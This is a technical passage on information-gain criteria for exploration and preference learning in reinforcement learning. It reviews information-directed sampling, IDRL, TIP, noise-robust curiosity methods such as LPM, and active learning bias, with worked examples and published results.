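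Viteri and colleagues prove a result for cases where the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each of them some probability. If one policy's record can be used to reproduce another's but not the reverse, the first policy has a strictly larger undiscounted total of information gain. The proof first shows that if a policy has nearly the same total, its record can be used to reproduce the better record with a small error, averaged over the worlds. If the least likely world has probability a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any one world. For example, if a = 0.01 and the average error is 0.001, the error in every world is at most 0.1.

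The alarm environment has infinitely many worlds, one for each possible delay and one for no alarm, so there is no smallest probability a. The prior's entropy is two bits, and every policy eventually gains both bits. If an agent skips inspection, the probability it gives to a future alarm shrinks towards zero as long as no alarm sounds. Its average uncertainty tends to zero, although its worst-case error does not. Without discounting, inspection and play therefore have equal information gain.

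Discounting breaks this tie in favour of inspection, but it can cause mistakes in other cases. Suppose an agent can press only one of two buttons. The first immediately reveals one bit, and the second reveals that bit and another, both after ten steps. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step values the first button at 1 bit and the second at 0.70, so it chooses to learn less. The agents that Joseph and colleagues trained discount by 0.99 per step, which halves the value of information that arrives after about 69 steps.

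All these results assume exact beliefs and perfect optimisation, which no neural agent has. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always favours the better explorer, even with infinitely many worlds. It directly measures how well a policy's record can reproduce other records, but no general algorithm can compute it. In a planning test on 22 small sets of worlds, a finite version gave a lower worst-case error than the Brier reward in 18, with two ties and two losses. An earlier test with fewer targets had produced no wins.

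Some environments have no best explorer. In another of their examples, the agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits, and no later action can reveal the other. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, revealing either one gains exactly one bit of information, so the score gives the agent no reason to choose one over the other, even if only one matters for its task.

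## Which information is worth having for the task?

Expected information gain weights every bit of information about the unknown equally, whether or not the agent's task depends on it. This is a problem for exploring agents and for systems that ask people questions, since a person has many tastes that will never affect what the system does.

Suppose a robot delivers a parcel by one of two routes. The route across the grass takes three minutes and the paved one takes five, and each minute costs 1. The robot is unsure of two things about the owner, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. The weight on crossing grass, g, is either 0 or −5. The weight on hearing the doorbell, b, is either 1 or −1, and the robot has to ring the bell at the end of both routes. The returns are

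Grass: −3 + g + b

Pavement: −5 + b

The difference is 2 + g. The grass route is therefore better if g is 0 and the paved one if g is −5, whatever the owner thinks of the bell. Without asking anything, the robot should take the pavement, which costs it 2 half of the time, or 1 on average. If the owner answers without error, these are the effects of one question:

| Question | Information about the weights (bits) | Information about the best route (bits) | Expected loss afterwards |
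|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Does the bell bother you? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does crossing the grass bother you? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

BALD gives the two questions the same score. If the owner answered the grass question correctly only 90% of the time, its score would be 0.53 bits, and BALD would select the useless question instead.

The best policy π* is determined by θ, so the chain rule splits any observation's information into two parts:

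I(θ; y) = I(π*; y) + I(θ; y | π*)

The last term is the information y provides about θ that has no bearing on which policy is best. For the bell question, this term equals the full one bit that the answer provides.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, drop the last term and weigh what remains against its cost. They study bandit problems, in which an agent with no states to move between repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. Let A* be the action that is really best and Y_a what the agent would observe after action a. Each action then has two scores:

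Δ(a) = E[ R(A*) − R(a) ]

g(a) = I(A*; Y_a)

Δ(a) is the expected regret, the reward the agent expects to lose on this step by choosing a instead of the best action. The information gain g(a) concerns only the identity of the best action. Information-directed sampling (IDS) chooses actions with the probabilities π that minimise

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

where Δ(π) and g(π) are averages under π. This ratio is the squared regret paid per bit.

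Suppose a familiar action succeeds half of the time. A new one succeeds three times in four with probability 0.1, and otherwise only one time in four. The familiar action has an expected regret of 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, and teaches nothing. The new one has an expected regret of 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225, and provides 0.07 bits. If the agent tries the new action with probability q, the ratio is

Ψ(q) = (0.025 + 0.2q)² / (0.07q)

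The information ratio is smallest at q = 0.125, so IDS tries the new action one time in eight. If successes raise the probability that the new action is better up to one third, q reaches 1 and IDS tries it every time. Russo and Van Roy prove that IDS never needs to randomise over more than two actions.

An alternative rule, the knowledge gradient, values an observation only if it could immediately change the agent's decision, and it fails here. A single success would raise the new action's expected reward to 0.375, still below 0.5, so the trial has zero value under this rule. The agent therefore never tries the new action and indefinitely loses an average of 0.025 per step.

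IDS can also choose an action known not to be the best. Suppose one of eight slots pays 1 and the others pay nothing. A ninth slot pays at most one half, but the amount identifies the winner. Trying one of the eight has an expected regret of 0.875 and yields 0.54 bits, so the ratio of squared regret to information is 1.41. The ninth has an expected regret of 0.83 and yields 3 bits, for a ratio of 0.23. IDS plays the ninth slot once and then plays the winner. Thompson sampling, a common method, picks each action with the probability that it is best, so it never plays the ninth slot and accumulates an average regret of 3.5 before finding the winner.

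Another of Russo and Van Roy's examples shows how rewarding all information can lead to worse decisions. A shop can display any selection of n products. The customer takes their favourite among those on display, and the shop earns 1 if it is their favourite overall, 1/2 if it is their second favourite, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. Displaying everything is best whatever the customer's tastes, so the shop doesn't need to learn them. Now add a bonus of 0.2 per nat for information about the customer's full ranking of 100 products. Once the shop has seen the customer's favourite, displaying everything again scores 1. Hiding the favourite scores 0.5 + 0.2 ln 99, or 1.42, so the shop withholds the product the customer most wants to learn about their other tastes. IDS would display everything, because the best action is already certain and there is no information to gain about it. IDS would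 likewise ignore the uncertain action in the VIME reviewer's example, where one reward was exactly 10 and the other at most 9.

The ratio also leads to a guarantee. Each step's expected regret is √(Ψg). If Ψ never exceeds C, a standard inequality bounds the total over T steps by √(C × T × total information). By the chain rule, the total information about A* cannot exceed its initial entropy, so

Regret(T) ≤ √( C × H(A*) × T )

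With K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most K/2 when information is measured in nats. If the agent seeks information about all of θ, the corresponding bound contains H(θ) instead of H(A*). In the shop, H(A*) is zero, while the entropy of a ranking of 100 products is 364 nats.

Russo and Van Roy simulated ten actions with unknown success rates for 1,000 steps. IDS had an average regret of 18.0, against 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 51.0 for the knowledge gradient. This was far below the guaranteed bound for IDS on this problem, which is about 107. The main drawback of IDS is that the information about the best action can be hard to calculate when there are many actions.

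### Questions that separate good policies

In reinforcement learning, the "action" to identify is a whole policy, and there are far too many to keep a probability for each. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason not to maximise I(π*; y) directly. The other is that if two policies have almost the same return, it hardly matters which is best, yet finding out can still be worth a full bit. Their method, IDRL, therefore targets the difference in return between policies:

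1. It draws several reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each. These are the candidates that might be optimal.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question with the most expected information about that difference.
4. It updates the posterior with the reply and, at intervals, replaces the candidates.

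When no questions are left, the method trains a policy on the average reward under the posterior. For the delivery robot, the difference in return is 2 + g. The bell term cancels out of this difference, so a question about the bell scores zero.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two policies could be optimal. Both collect a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the choice between them depends only on the values of an apple and some corn. If the robot's beliefs about the foods are independent with variance 1, the difference in return between the two policies has variance 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers this to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then lowers it to 0, while ratings of the cherry and the pear would leave it at 2. The robot therefore needs only two ratings to choose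 a policy, whereas learning the whole reward function would take four.

If the reward model is a Gaussian process and each reply is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, the choices in steps 2 and 3 have exact formulas. Maximising entropy in step 2 means choosing the pair with the largest variance, and step 3 means choosing the question that leaves the smallest variance.

The clearest results come from a corridor in which a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal. A program rated short clips of movement, and the researchers measured the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings, over 30 seeds:

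| How the system picks clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by ordinary information gain did slightly worse than choosing them at random. Its queries covered the whole corridor, including places irrelevant to improving the policy. IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved to other clips as the policy improved. Its policies were much better, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

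IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tests. In the simulated driving task of Sadigh and colleagues, it only slightly outperformed ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural reward model and tested it on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five seeds each. This version learned good policies faster on average, but did worse than random questions on a few tasks, including the running cheetah. Because it trains three extra policies, a run took about 80 hours instead of 20. In the swimming corridor, IDRL took about 40 hours and the other methods two or three. The extra time is justified only if replies are hard to get and the simulation takes little compute, which Lindner and colleagues state as an assumption.

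### Exploring for the best trajectory

An exploring agent can make the same change of target. Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, assume that the agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics. The unknown they target is τ*, the sequence of states and actions that the best policy would produce. Their method, Trajectory Information Planning (TIP), models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and chooses each action as follows:

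1. It draws several possible dynamics functions from the posterior.
2. It plans in each one as if it were true, which gives a set of possible best trajectories.
3. For a proposed sequence of actions, it predicts the set of next states S′ and computes

   EIG = H(S′ | data) − E[ H(S′ | data, τ*) ]

To compute the second term, it adds each sampled trajectory to the data as if the agent had observed it. It then searches for the action sequence with the highest score, takes the first action, and plans again.

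The score is high where the agent's predictions are uncertain and knowing the best trajectory would reduce that uncertainty. A region that no plausible best trajectory depends on scores close to zero, even if it is unfamiliar. TIP computes both entropies jointly over the whole sequence, so it does not count overlapping information twice. When exploration ends, the agent plans only to maximize reward.

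Mehta and colleagues compared TIP with agents that used the same model and planner but a different score. These are the median numbers of environment steps each needed to match a controller that knew the true dynamics, over five seeds:

| Task | TIP | Same target, scores added up | Information about all the dynamics | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 36 | 46 |
| Cart and pole | 131 | 141 | 161 | 201 |
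| Plasma pressure | 46 | 76 | 276 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Robot arm | 251 | over 400 | over 1,000 | 751 |

On the plasma pressure and robot arm tasks, an agent that sought information about all the dynamics needed more data than one that didn't seek information at all. TIP's model had the lowest error at the points the controller used when planning, but not at points drawn uniformly from the state space. As with IDRL, the agent did better on the task without a more accurate model overall.

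TIP's predecessor, BARL, appeared in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). BARL could sample any action in any state without first reaching that state, as some simulators allow, and needed 5 to 1,000 times less data than leading model-based methods. TIP has to reach a state before sampling it, yet it needed less data than BARL on both plasma tasks. Mehta and colleagues suspect that BARL's search was too crude, since it scored a random set of points and took the best one. They say that TIP requires a lot of computation and depends on dynamics that a Gaussian process can model well. All the experiments, including the plasma tasks, were simulations.

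### Aiming at a chosen quantity

Two 2026 papers use other targets for preference queries. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from the fact that people rarely attend to everything when they show a robot what to do. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but give little attention to how close it comes to a person. A robot that learns from these demonstrations will form a confident but wrong belief about the neglected feature, and will use its first questions to correct that belief.

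Their method changes the prior and keeps the acquisition function the same. It relies on an earlier method by the same group, which sorts features into three categories using the variation in the demonstrations and votes from a language model. For features the person demonstrated well, the robot keeps what it learned. For neglected features it makes the prior flat, and for features irrelevant to the task it concentrates the prior near a weight of zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the robot asks about them when it chooses questions by ordinary information gain.

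In two simulated tasks with a robot arm, this raised the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Keeping the original belief and maximising information about the neglected weights worked less well. A well-chosen question is evidently less useful if the robot must first correct a false belief.

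The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the edited prior and these explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study did not test what happens when the robot is wrong about what it needs to learn. In simulation, labelling a well-demonstrated feature as neglected made the robot discard correct information and start from a worse position. With a single neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but the reward then declined as the robot asked more questions. Replies that consider only one feature do not show how to balance it against the others.

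Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, apply targeting to medicine. A Parkinson's drug may reduce tremor but impair cognition, and no standard scale combines the two. Their system shows a clinician two outcome profiles and asks which is better. What it wants to know is Ψ_x, the probability that, for patients with characteristics x, an outcome under one treatment would be preferable to an outcome under the other. The first treatment is the better choice when Ψ_x is above one half. The score of a question c is

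average over target patients x of I( Ψ_x; reply to c )

Their example has two features, mobility and pain relief, with unknown weights θ₁ and θ₂ that are equally likely to be positive or negative. In half of the comparisons between treated and untreated outcomes, treatment improves both features by one unit. In the other half, it improves mobility by one unit and worsens pain relief by one. Their score for a question about pain relief alone is zero, whereas BALD would rate it at about 0.28 bits if the weights and the noise in the replies both have a standard deviation of 1. Zero is appropriate because the effects on pain relief cancel, so the better treatment depends only on whether θ₁ is positive.

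Giordani and colleagues simulated 2,000 patients from real Parkinson's data, with 13 outcomes each, and a clinician to answer the questions. They compared their score with random choice, BALD, and EPIG, which seeks information about the reply to each treated–untreated comparison separately. These are the mean squared errors in Ψ_x after 80 questions, in thousandths, over 15 seeds:

| Size of treatment effect | Random | BALD | EPIG | Targeting Ψ_x |
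|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the treatments hardly differed, the target made no difference. With a mild effect, the three active methods predicted the clinician's replies to new questions about equally well, within about one percentage point, but their errors in Ψ_x differed by factors of two to five at most budgets. Testing the preference model alone would not have revealed this difference. The simulated clinician answered exactly as the fitted choice model assumes, but real clinicians will not.

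### When the task changes

The doorbell question becomes useful if the robot's job changes. Suppose that some deliveries have only a paved route and the robot may leave the parcel without ringing. Not knowing the owner's view of the bell then leads to an average loss of 0.5 per delivery, compared with 1 for not knowing about the grass on the original job. If the robot expects more than two of the new deliveries for every original one, it should ask about the bell first.

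TIP's model would probably be a poor starting point for a task in a part of the state space that TIP didn't need to explore, which is a reason to learn broadly, as Plan2Explore did with the simulated cheetah. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model for use in other environments, and suggest targeting good policies over a distribution of environments instead. Giordani and colleagues do something similar by averaging over a patient population, but they warn that the result may be less accurate for groups that are rare in that population. A distribution of tasks would have the same weakness, and somebody would have to specify it in advance.

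Even for a single fixed task, the agent has to guess what matters before it knows enough to be sure. IDRL can only distinguish between its candidate policies, which come from its current beliefs. In the corridor experiment, IDRL reduced the swimming robot's regret by 9.4 compared with random questions when it kept updating its candidates, but by only 4.2 when it chose them once at the start. For the four-legged robot, the reductions were about 13 and 3. Most of the benefit of targeting questions therefore came from updating the candidates as replies arrived, which is also the step that takes the most computation.

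## Does information gain keep an agent from being drawn to random noise?

An exploring agent can spend its time on observations that teach it almost nothing. The usual example is a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so an agent rewarded for its prediction error keeps earning reward for as long as it watches.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) put a television into a simulated maze to test whether random noise distracts a curious agent. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal, which gave the only reward. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed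 drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training. Burda and colleagues built this test because they had not seen the problem in any of the games they tried. They warn that it can also occur in a world without randomness, because an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, or has too simple a model, also makes prediction errors that never shrink.

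Some of these agents already had a partial defence. They predicted features from a network that infers the agent's action from two successive images, and such features tend to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence. This works for a television that changes by itself, but Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that it fails once the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then depends on what the agent does. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls such features an easy workaround, which seems too optimistic.

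*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards, Storkey and colleagues, 2018) lists the possible causes of a prediction error: too little data, randomness, missing information or an inadequate model, and training that fails to find the best fit. Of these, only too little data is a reason to explore.

### What noise does to each reward

In the one-weight model with its N(0, 1) prior, more noise raises the expected squared error but lowers the expected information gain. If the noise has variance v instead of 1, the expected squared error of the first prediction is 1 + v and the expected information gain is ½ ln(1 + 1/v).

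| Noise variance | Expected squared error | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.005 |

The extra noise makes the observation 50 times as attractive to an agent that seeks errors, but one-seventieth as attractive to an agent that seeks information. This difference remains after the agent has learned θ exactly, because the squared error still averages 100 while the information gain is zero.

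*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes a grid world in which a tile next to the starting position produces random observations. Two agents that seek improbable observations stop at the tile and never explore. A third, which seeks information gain, explores normally because watching the tile does not change its posterior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) makes the same distinction in theory. Both kinds of agent eventually behave optimally in any deterministic computable environment, but noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

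### When the agent misjudges the noise

The calculation above assumes that the agent knows how noisy its observations are. Suppose the true noise variance is 100 but the agent's model has it fixed at 1. The agent then treats every reading as good evidence about θ and moves its estimate halfway towards it. VIME's reward for the first reading is still 0.097 + y²/8 nats, but y² now averages 101, so the reward averages about 12.7 nats, compared with 0.35 for a quiet source. The agent is therefore strongly drawn to the noisy source, which is the problem information gain was supposed to remove.

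This bonus shrinks over time, since even a mistaken agent becomes more certain with each reading. After n readings it is roughly 50/n nats, so the agent needs about 140 readings before the bonus from the noisy source falls below the bonus from a first reading of a quiet one. Dividing the bonus by a running median, as VIME does, could cancel much of that decline. If the agent has equal experience of both sources, the noisy one gives a bonus about 100 times as large, however many readings the agent takes.

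An agent that computes the expected gain before taking a reading makes a milder mistake. Its score depends on the noise level it assumes, not on the observed value y, so it expects 0.35 nats from the first reading of either source. That estimate is 70 times too high for the noisy source, so the agent will waste readings there, but it has no reason to prefer that source to the other one.

### Noise that varies from state to state

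When the noise is equally strong everywhere, predictive entropy ranks states in the same order as information gain, as in the derivation of ensemble disagreement. But real noise usually varies between states. For example, a car's motion may be easy to predict on dry tarmac and hard to predict on gravel. The table shows three states, each with the prior N(0, 1) for its unknown average outcome. The noise variance is 1 in the two quiet states and 100 in the noisy one.

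| State | Variance of the estimated average | Predictive variance | Predictive entropy (nats) | Expected gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, never tried | 1 | 2 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Quiet, tried 1,000 times | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.42 | 0.0005 |
| Noisy, tried 1,000 times | 0.09 | 100.09 | 3.72 | 0.0005 |

Predictive variance and predictive entropy both send the agent back to the noisy state it already knows well. The variance of the estimated average, which ensemble disagreement approximates, correctly ranks the untried state highest. However, it is about 90 times as high for the familiar noisy state as for the familiar quiet one, although another visit to either is worth about the same. An agent can correct this by comparing the disagreement with the local noise, which requires networks that predict a variance as well as an average.

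Caron and colleagues tested networks of this kind on a version of MountainCar in which the noise was stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. While a random policy drove the car, they recorded three possible bonuses each time they retrained the ensemble. Expected information gain fell towards zero, at nearly the same rate as in a version with constant noise. Prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero, and the entropy was consistently higher when the noise varied.

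They then let agents plan 100 steps ahead with either bonus and gave them 1,000 steps to get the car out. With varying noise, the agent that sought information gain succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the agent that sought entropy in 8. With constant noise, they succeeded in 17 and 10. Most of the gap therefore remains even when the two scores should agree on which states are best, which makes this weaker evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty than the first result alone suggests. Caron and colleagues point to approximation errors in the ensemble. Another reason may be that the entropy bonus never fades and so keeps competing with the task's reward.

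### Rewarding progress instead of error

An agent can also try to avoid noise without a posterior, by seeking transitions on which its error is shrinking. According to Mavor-Parker and colleagues, this was the first remedy proposed, in 1991. The simplest version measures the error on a transition before and after training on it once, and rewards the decrease.

An agent can still be drawn to noise if the same transition is used both to update its model and to measure how much the model improved. Suppose the model is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation. Its error on that observation then shrinks by a tenth, whether the observation was informative or random noise. The reward is therefore just a tenth of the prediction error, which stays high when the agent watches a television showing static.

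Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared this version with several others on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The cells in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary, and its score is its model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps. These are means over five seeds:

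| What the agent seeks | Error on the predictable half |
|---|---|
| Large prediction errors | 7.11 |
| Pixel patterns on which it fails to imitate a random network | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step drop in error | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Locations on which it fails to imitate a random network | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

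A model that predicted one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought large errors had learned nothing useful about the predictable cells. Random network distillation resists noise when its input is the agent's location, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. When the input is the pattern itself, each new burst of static gives the trained network a new output to learn to predict.

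The one-step drop in error did much better than expected from the running-average example, but still worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain after each update, and subtracts that prediction from the current error. The critic's estimate came within 5% of the true noise level of the random cells after 400 steps, long before the main model had learned the patterns. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent using this method spent 71% of its time in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random movement. Random movement is hard to beat here because the grid has no walls. The comparison also leaves out ensembles and Bayesian models, so it gives little evidence about how a learned noise level compares with information gain.

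### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid scoring the model twice on the same observation. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), uses a dynamics model and a separate error model, and retrains both at regular intervals:

1. The agent acts, and the program computes the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error on the new observation, before training on it.
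2. It stores that error in a queue of recent errors.
3. At the next update, the dynamics model trains on the stored transitions, while the error model learns to predict the queued errors, which came from the version of the dynamics model before the update.
4. From then on, each step earns the reward

   r = predicted log error of the previous version − actual log error of the current version

If the agent watches static, the previous and current versions have about the same expected error, so the reward averages zero, though individual rewards fluctuate with the noise. If the agent is somewhere it is learning about, the current version's error is lower than the error model predicts, so the reward is positive.

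The logarithm makes the reward resemble information gain more closely than a plain difference in errors would. In the one-weight model, learning θ completely cuts the expected squared error by 1 whether the noise variance is 1 (from 2 to 1) or 100 (from 101 to 100). The average log error falls by 0.69 when the noise variance is 1 and by 0.01 when it is 100. Each of these drops is exactly twice the expected information gain from the first observation.

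Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that one rises with the other. Their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the gain, and that under certain conditions one is zero only if the other is. A large reward could still go with a small gain. The theorem also applies to a model scored on the data it was fitted to, whereas the algorithm scores the model on new observations.

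The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. One transition always led from a 0 to the same 0, and another led from a 1 to a random digit between 2 and 9. LPM's rewards for both reached zero after about 150 training steps. A method by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which subtracts a predicted noise variance from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards along the way. EDT, which rewards states that are far in time from those already seen in the current run, kept giving higher rewards to the random transition.

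The second environment was a three-room maze with camera images and 2,176 states to visit, tested over ten seeds. LPM visited the most states both when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the camera view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, EDT visited the most, 1,276, while LPM's overall average of 1,347.6 implies that it visited about 1,269. The paper's statement that LPM had the highest coverage in all three settings is therefore not quite right, but the gap without noise was only about seven states.

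In MountainCar it gave up more. Here the noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and returned random observations. These are the shares of 100 regions that each agent visited, over five seeds:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
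| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row is another example of the remote-control problem. LPM lost the least to noise, but its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is small compared with LPM's standard deviation of 14.6 points. Ensemble disagreement lost 30 points, which is consistent with the earlier calculation, where a noisy source keeps the predictions of separately trained networks different for longer. In the grid worlds with distractors, however, only Conditional Information Gain did better than disagreement.

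On three Atari games, each tested with and without random photographs shown in response to idle actions, LPM had the best score in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by less than 5% in every game, while the method that did best on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* fell to zero when noise was added. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. It needs only two networks, so it takes less computation than an ensemble. One likely weakness is that an agent must train on a region before it can show progress there, so LPM may give little reward for a first visit.

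### Laws and passing states

An agent with a perfect model of the noise can still end up watching it if its reward measures information about the wrong unknown. So far, θ has stood for the parameters of the dynamics, the fixed rules by which the environment changes. An agent may also be uncertain about the environment's current state, such as which face is up on a die under a cup.

Belikov works out the case of a fair die. The six faces are equally likely before each throw, and looking at the die removes all the uncertainty, so every look provides ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information about the state, no matter how many throws came before. But an agent that already knows the die is fair gains no information about the parameters, which are the probabilities of the six faces. If the agent starts out ignorant of these probabilities, then after a hundred throws it gains only about 0.025 nats of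 information about them from the next one.

The mistake is easy to make with a world model like Dreamer's, which predicts an internal state before each image arrives and revises it afterwards. The KL divergence between the prediction and the revision, which training already computes, is an information gain, but only about the state. If the television's picture is part of that state, static keeps earning a high reward. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, separate the two kinds of information gain and drop the one about states. They note that when an agent observes the state fully, information about the next state equals the entropy of the agent's prediction, which is what the agents stuck at the random tile were seeking.

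Tasks often require information about states. A robot looking for keys needs to know which drawer they are in, and it can't work that out from the laws of motion. The search ends once the robot finds the keys, because they stay where they are, whereas each new throw of a die makes the previous result useless.

Information gain about parameters only makes an agent indifferent to noise. Once the agent has learned all it can, static earns nothing, but neither does anything else, so the agent has no reason to leave. Furutanpey and Dustdar therefore subtract a penalty for random transitions:

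U = information gain about the parameters − λ × expected entropy of the next state given the parameters

The penalty could also keep an agent away from noisy places where it still has something to learn, so their program suspends it when the next few steps look informative. They acknowledge that the penalty conflicts with tasks in which the best states have highly variable outcomes. In a small game of catching butterflies that move at random, their agent caught 3.47 per run, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 1.72 for an agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement. However, catches are a doubtful measure of exploration, because an agent that had learned everything about the butterflies would have no reason to chase them.

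### Near-ties

In preference learning, the counterpart of random noise is a near-tie, a pair of options that the person values almost equally. Choosing questions by expected information gain favours easier questions over near-ties, but it requires an assumption about how reliably people answer.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, this assumption is a factor β that multiplies the difference in reward. With a high β, people nearly always pick the better option, even when it is only slightly better. Suppose a system assumes β = 6 when the true value is 1, and can ask one of two questions. In the first, the options differ in reward by 0.5 and the system has no idea which is better. In the second, they differ by 3 and the system is already 85% sure which is better.

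| Question | Computed value, β = 6 (bits) | Actual value, β = 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, preference unknown | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Clear difference, preference 85% known | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The system asks about the near-tie and learns almost nothing. It then gives the reply too much weight and assigns 95% probability to a preference that the evidence supports at only 62%. A system that sets β too low instead skips close comparisons that the person could have answered well.

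## What goes wrong when the model or its uncertainty estimate is wrong?

If only β is wrong, the system could learn it along with everything else. Two other faults are harder to repair. The model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. Or the model may be good enough but its uncertainty estimate poor, so that the learner is confident where it is wrong. Both faults do more damage when the learner chooses its own data, because it uses the model to decide what to observe as well as to interpret the result.

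### Active learning bias

Suppose a learner fits a straight line to y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the line will be used on values of x spread evenly over that range. With enough randomly chosen data, the learner finds the best possible line, y = x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error of 0.0056.

A learner that maximises expected information gain finds a different line. If v(x) is its uncertainty (as a variance) about the height of the line at x, and σ² is the variance of the noise, an observation at x is worth

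EIG(x) = ½ ln( 1 + v(x)/σ² )

The height of a line is always most uncertain at one end, so the learner makes every observation at x = 0 or x = 1. The line through those two points is y = x. Its error is 0.033, six times that of the best line, and more data only make the learner more certain of y = x. The formula for the uncertainty doesn't contain y, so the observed values don't affect where the learner looks next.

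Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues studied this effect in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). They credit Box and Draper (1959) with an early version for experiments planned in advance, but knew of no earlier study of it in Bayesian adaptive design, where the learner picks each observation by expected information gain.

In 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 observations each, the data came from quadratic curves. When the learner fitted a quadratic or a cubic, choosing its data reduced the error faster than random sampling did, and both methods ended at the same level. When it fitted a straight line, choosing its data led to worse predictions than random sampling did. The bias was larger when the best line matched the true curve less closely.

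The same failure occurred in preference learning, when simulated people chose between a gamble, such as even odds of winning or losing $10, and no change. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, the learner did better by choosing its questions than by asking random ones. It did worse when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows for distorted probabilities and a dislike of losses.

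Sloman and her co-authors found that the bias disappeared in the straight-line experiments when the learner assumed ten times as much noise. To find out why, they used the noisier model with the observations chosen under the original one, and the bias was still almost gone. The benefit therefore came mostly from less certain predictions rather than better data. In the x² example, the learner would still fit the line y = x if it assumed more noise. Its predictions would be just as far from the truth, but the researchers' measure of error would penalise them less because they would be less certain.

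They also suggest mixing in some exploratory observations. In the x² example, making half of the observations random would reduce the error from 0.033 to 0.0125, which is still more than twice the error from random data alone.

### Choosing data that offset the error

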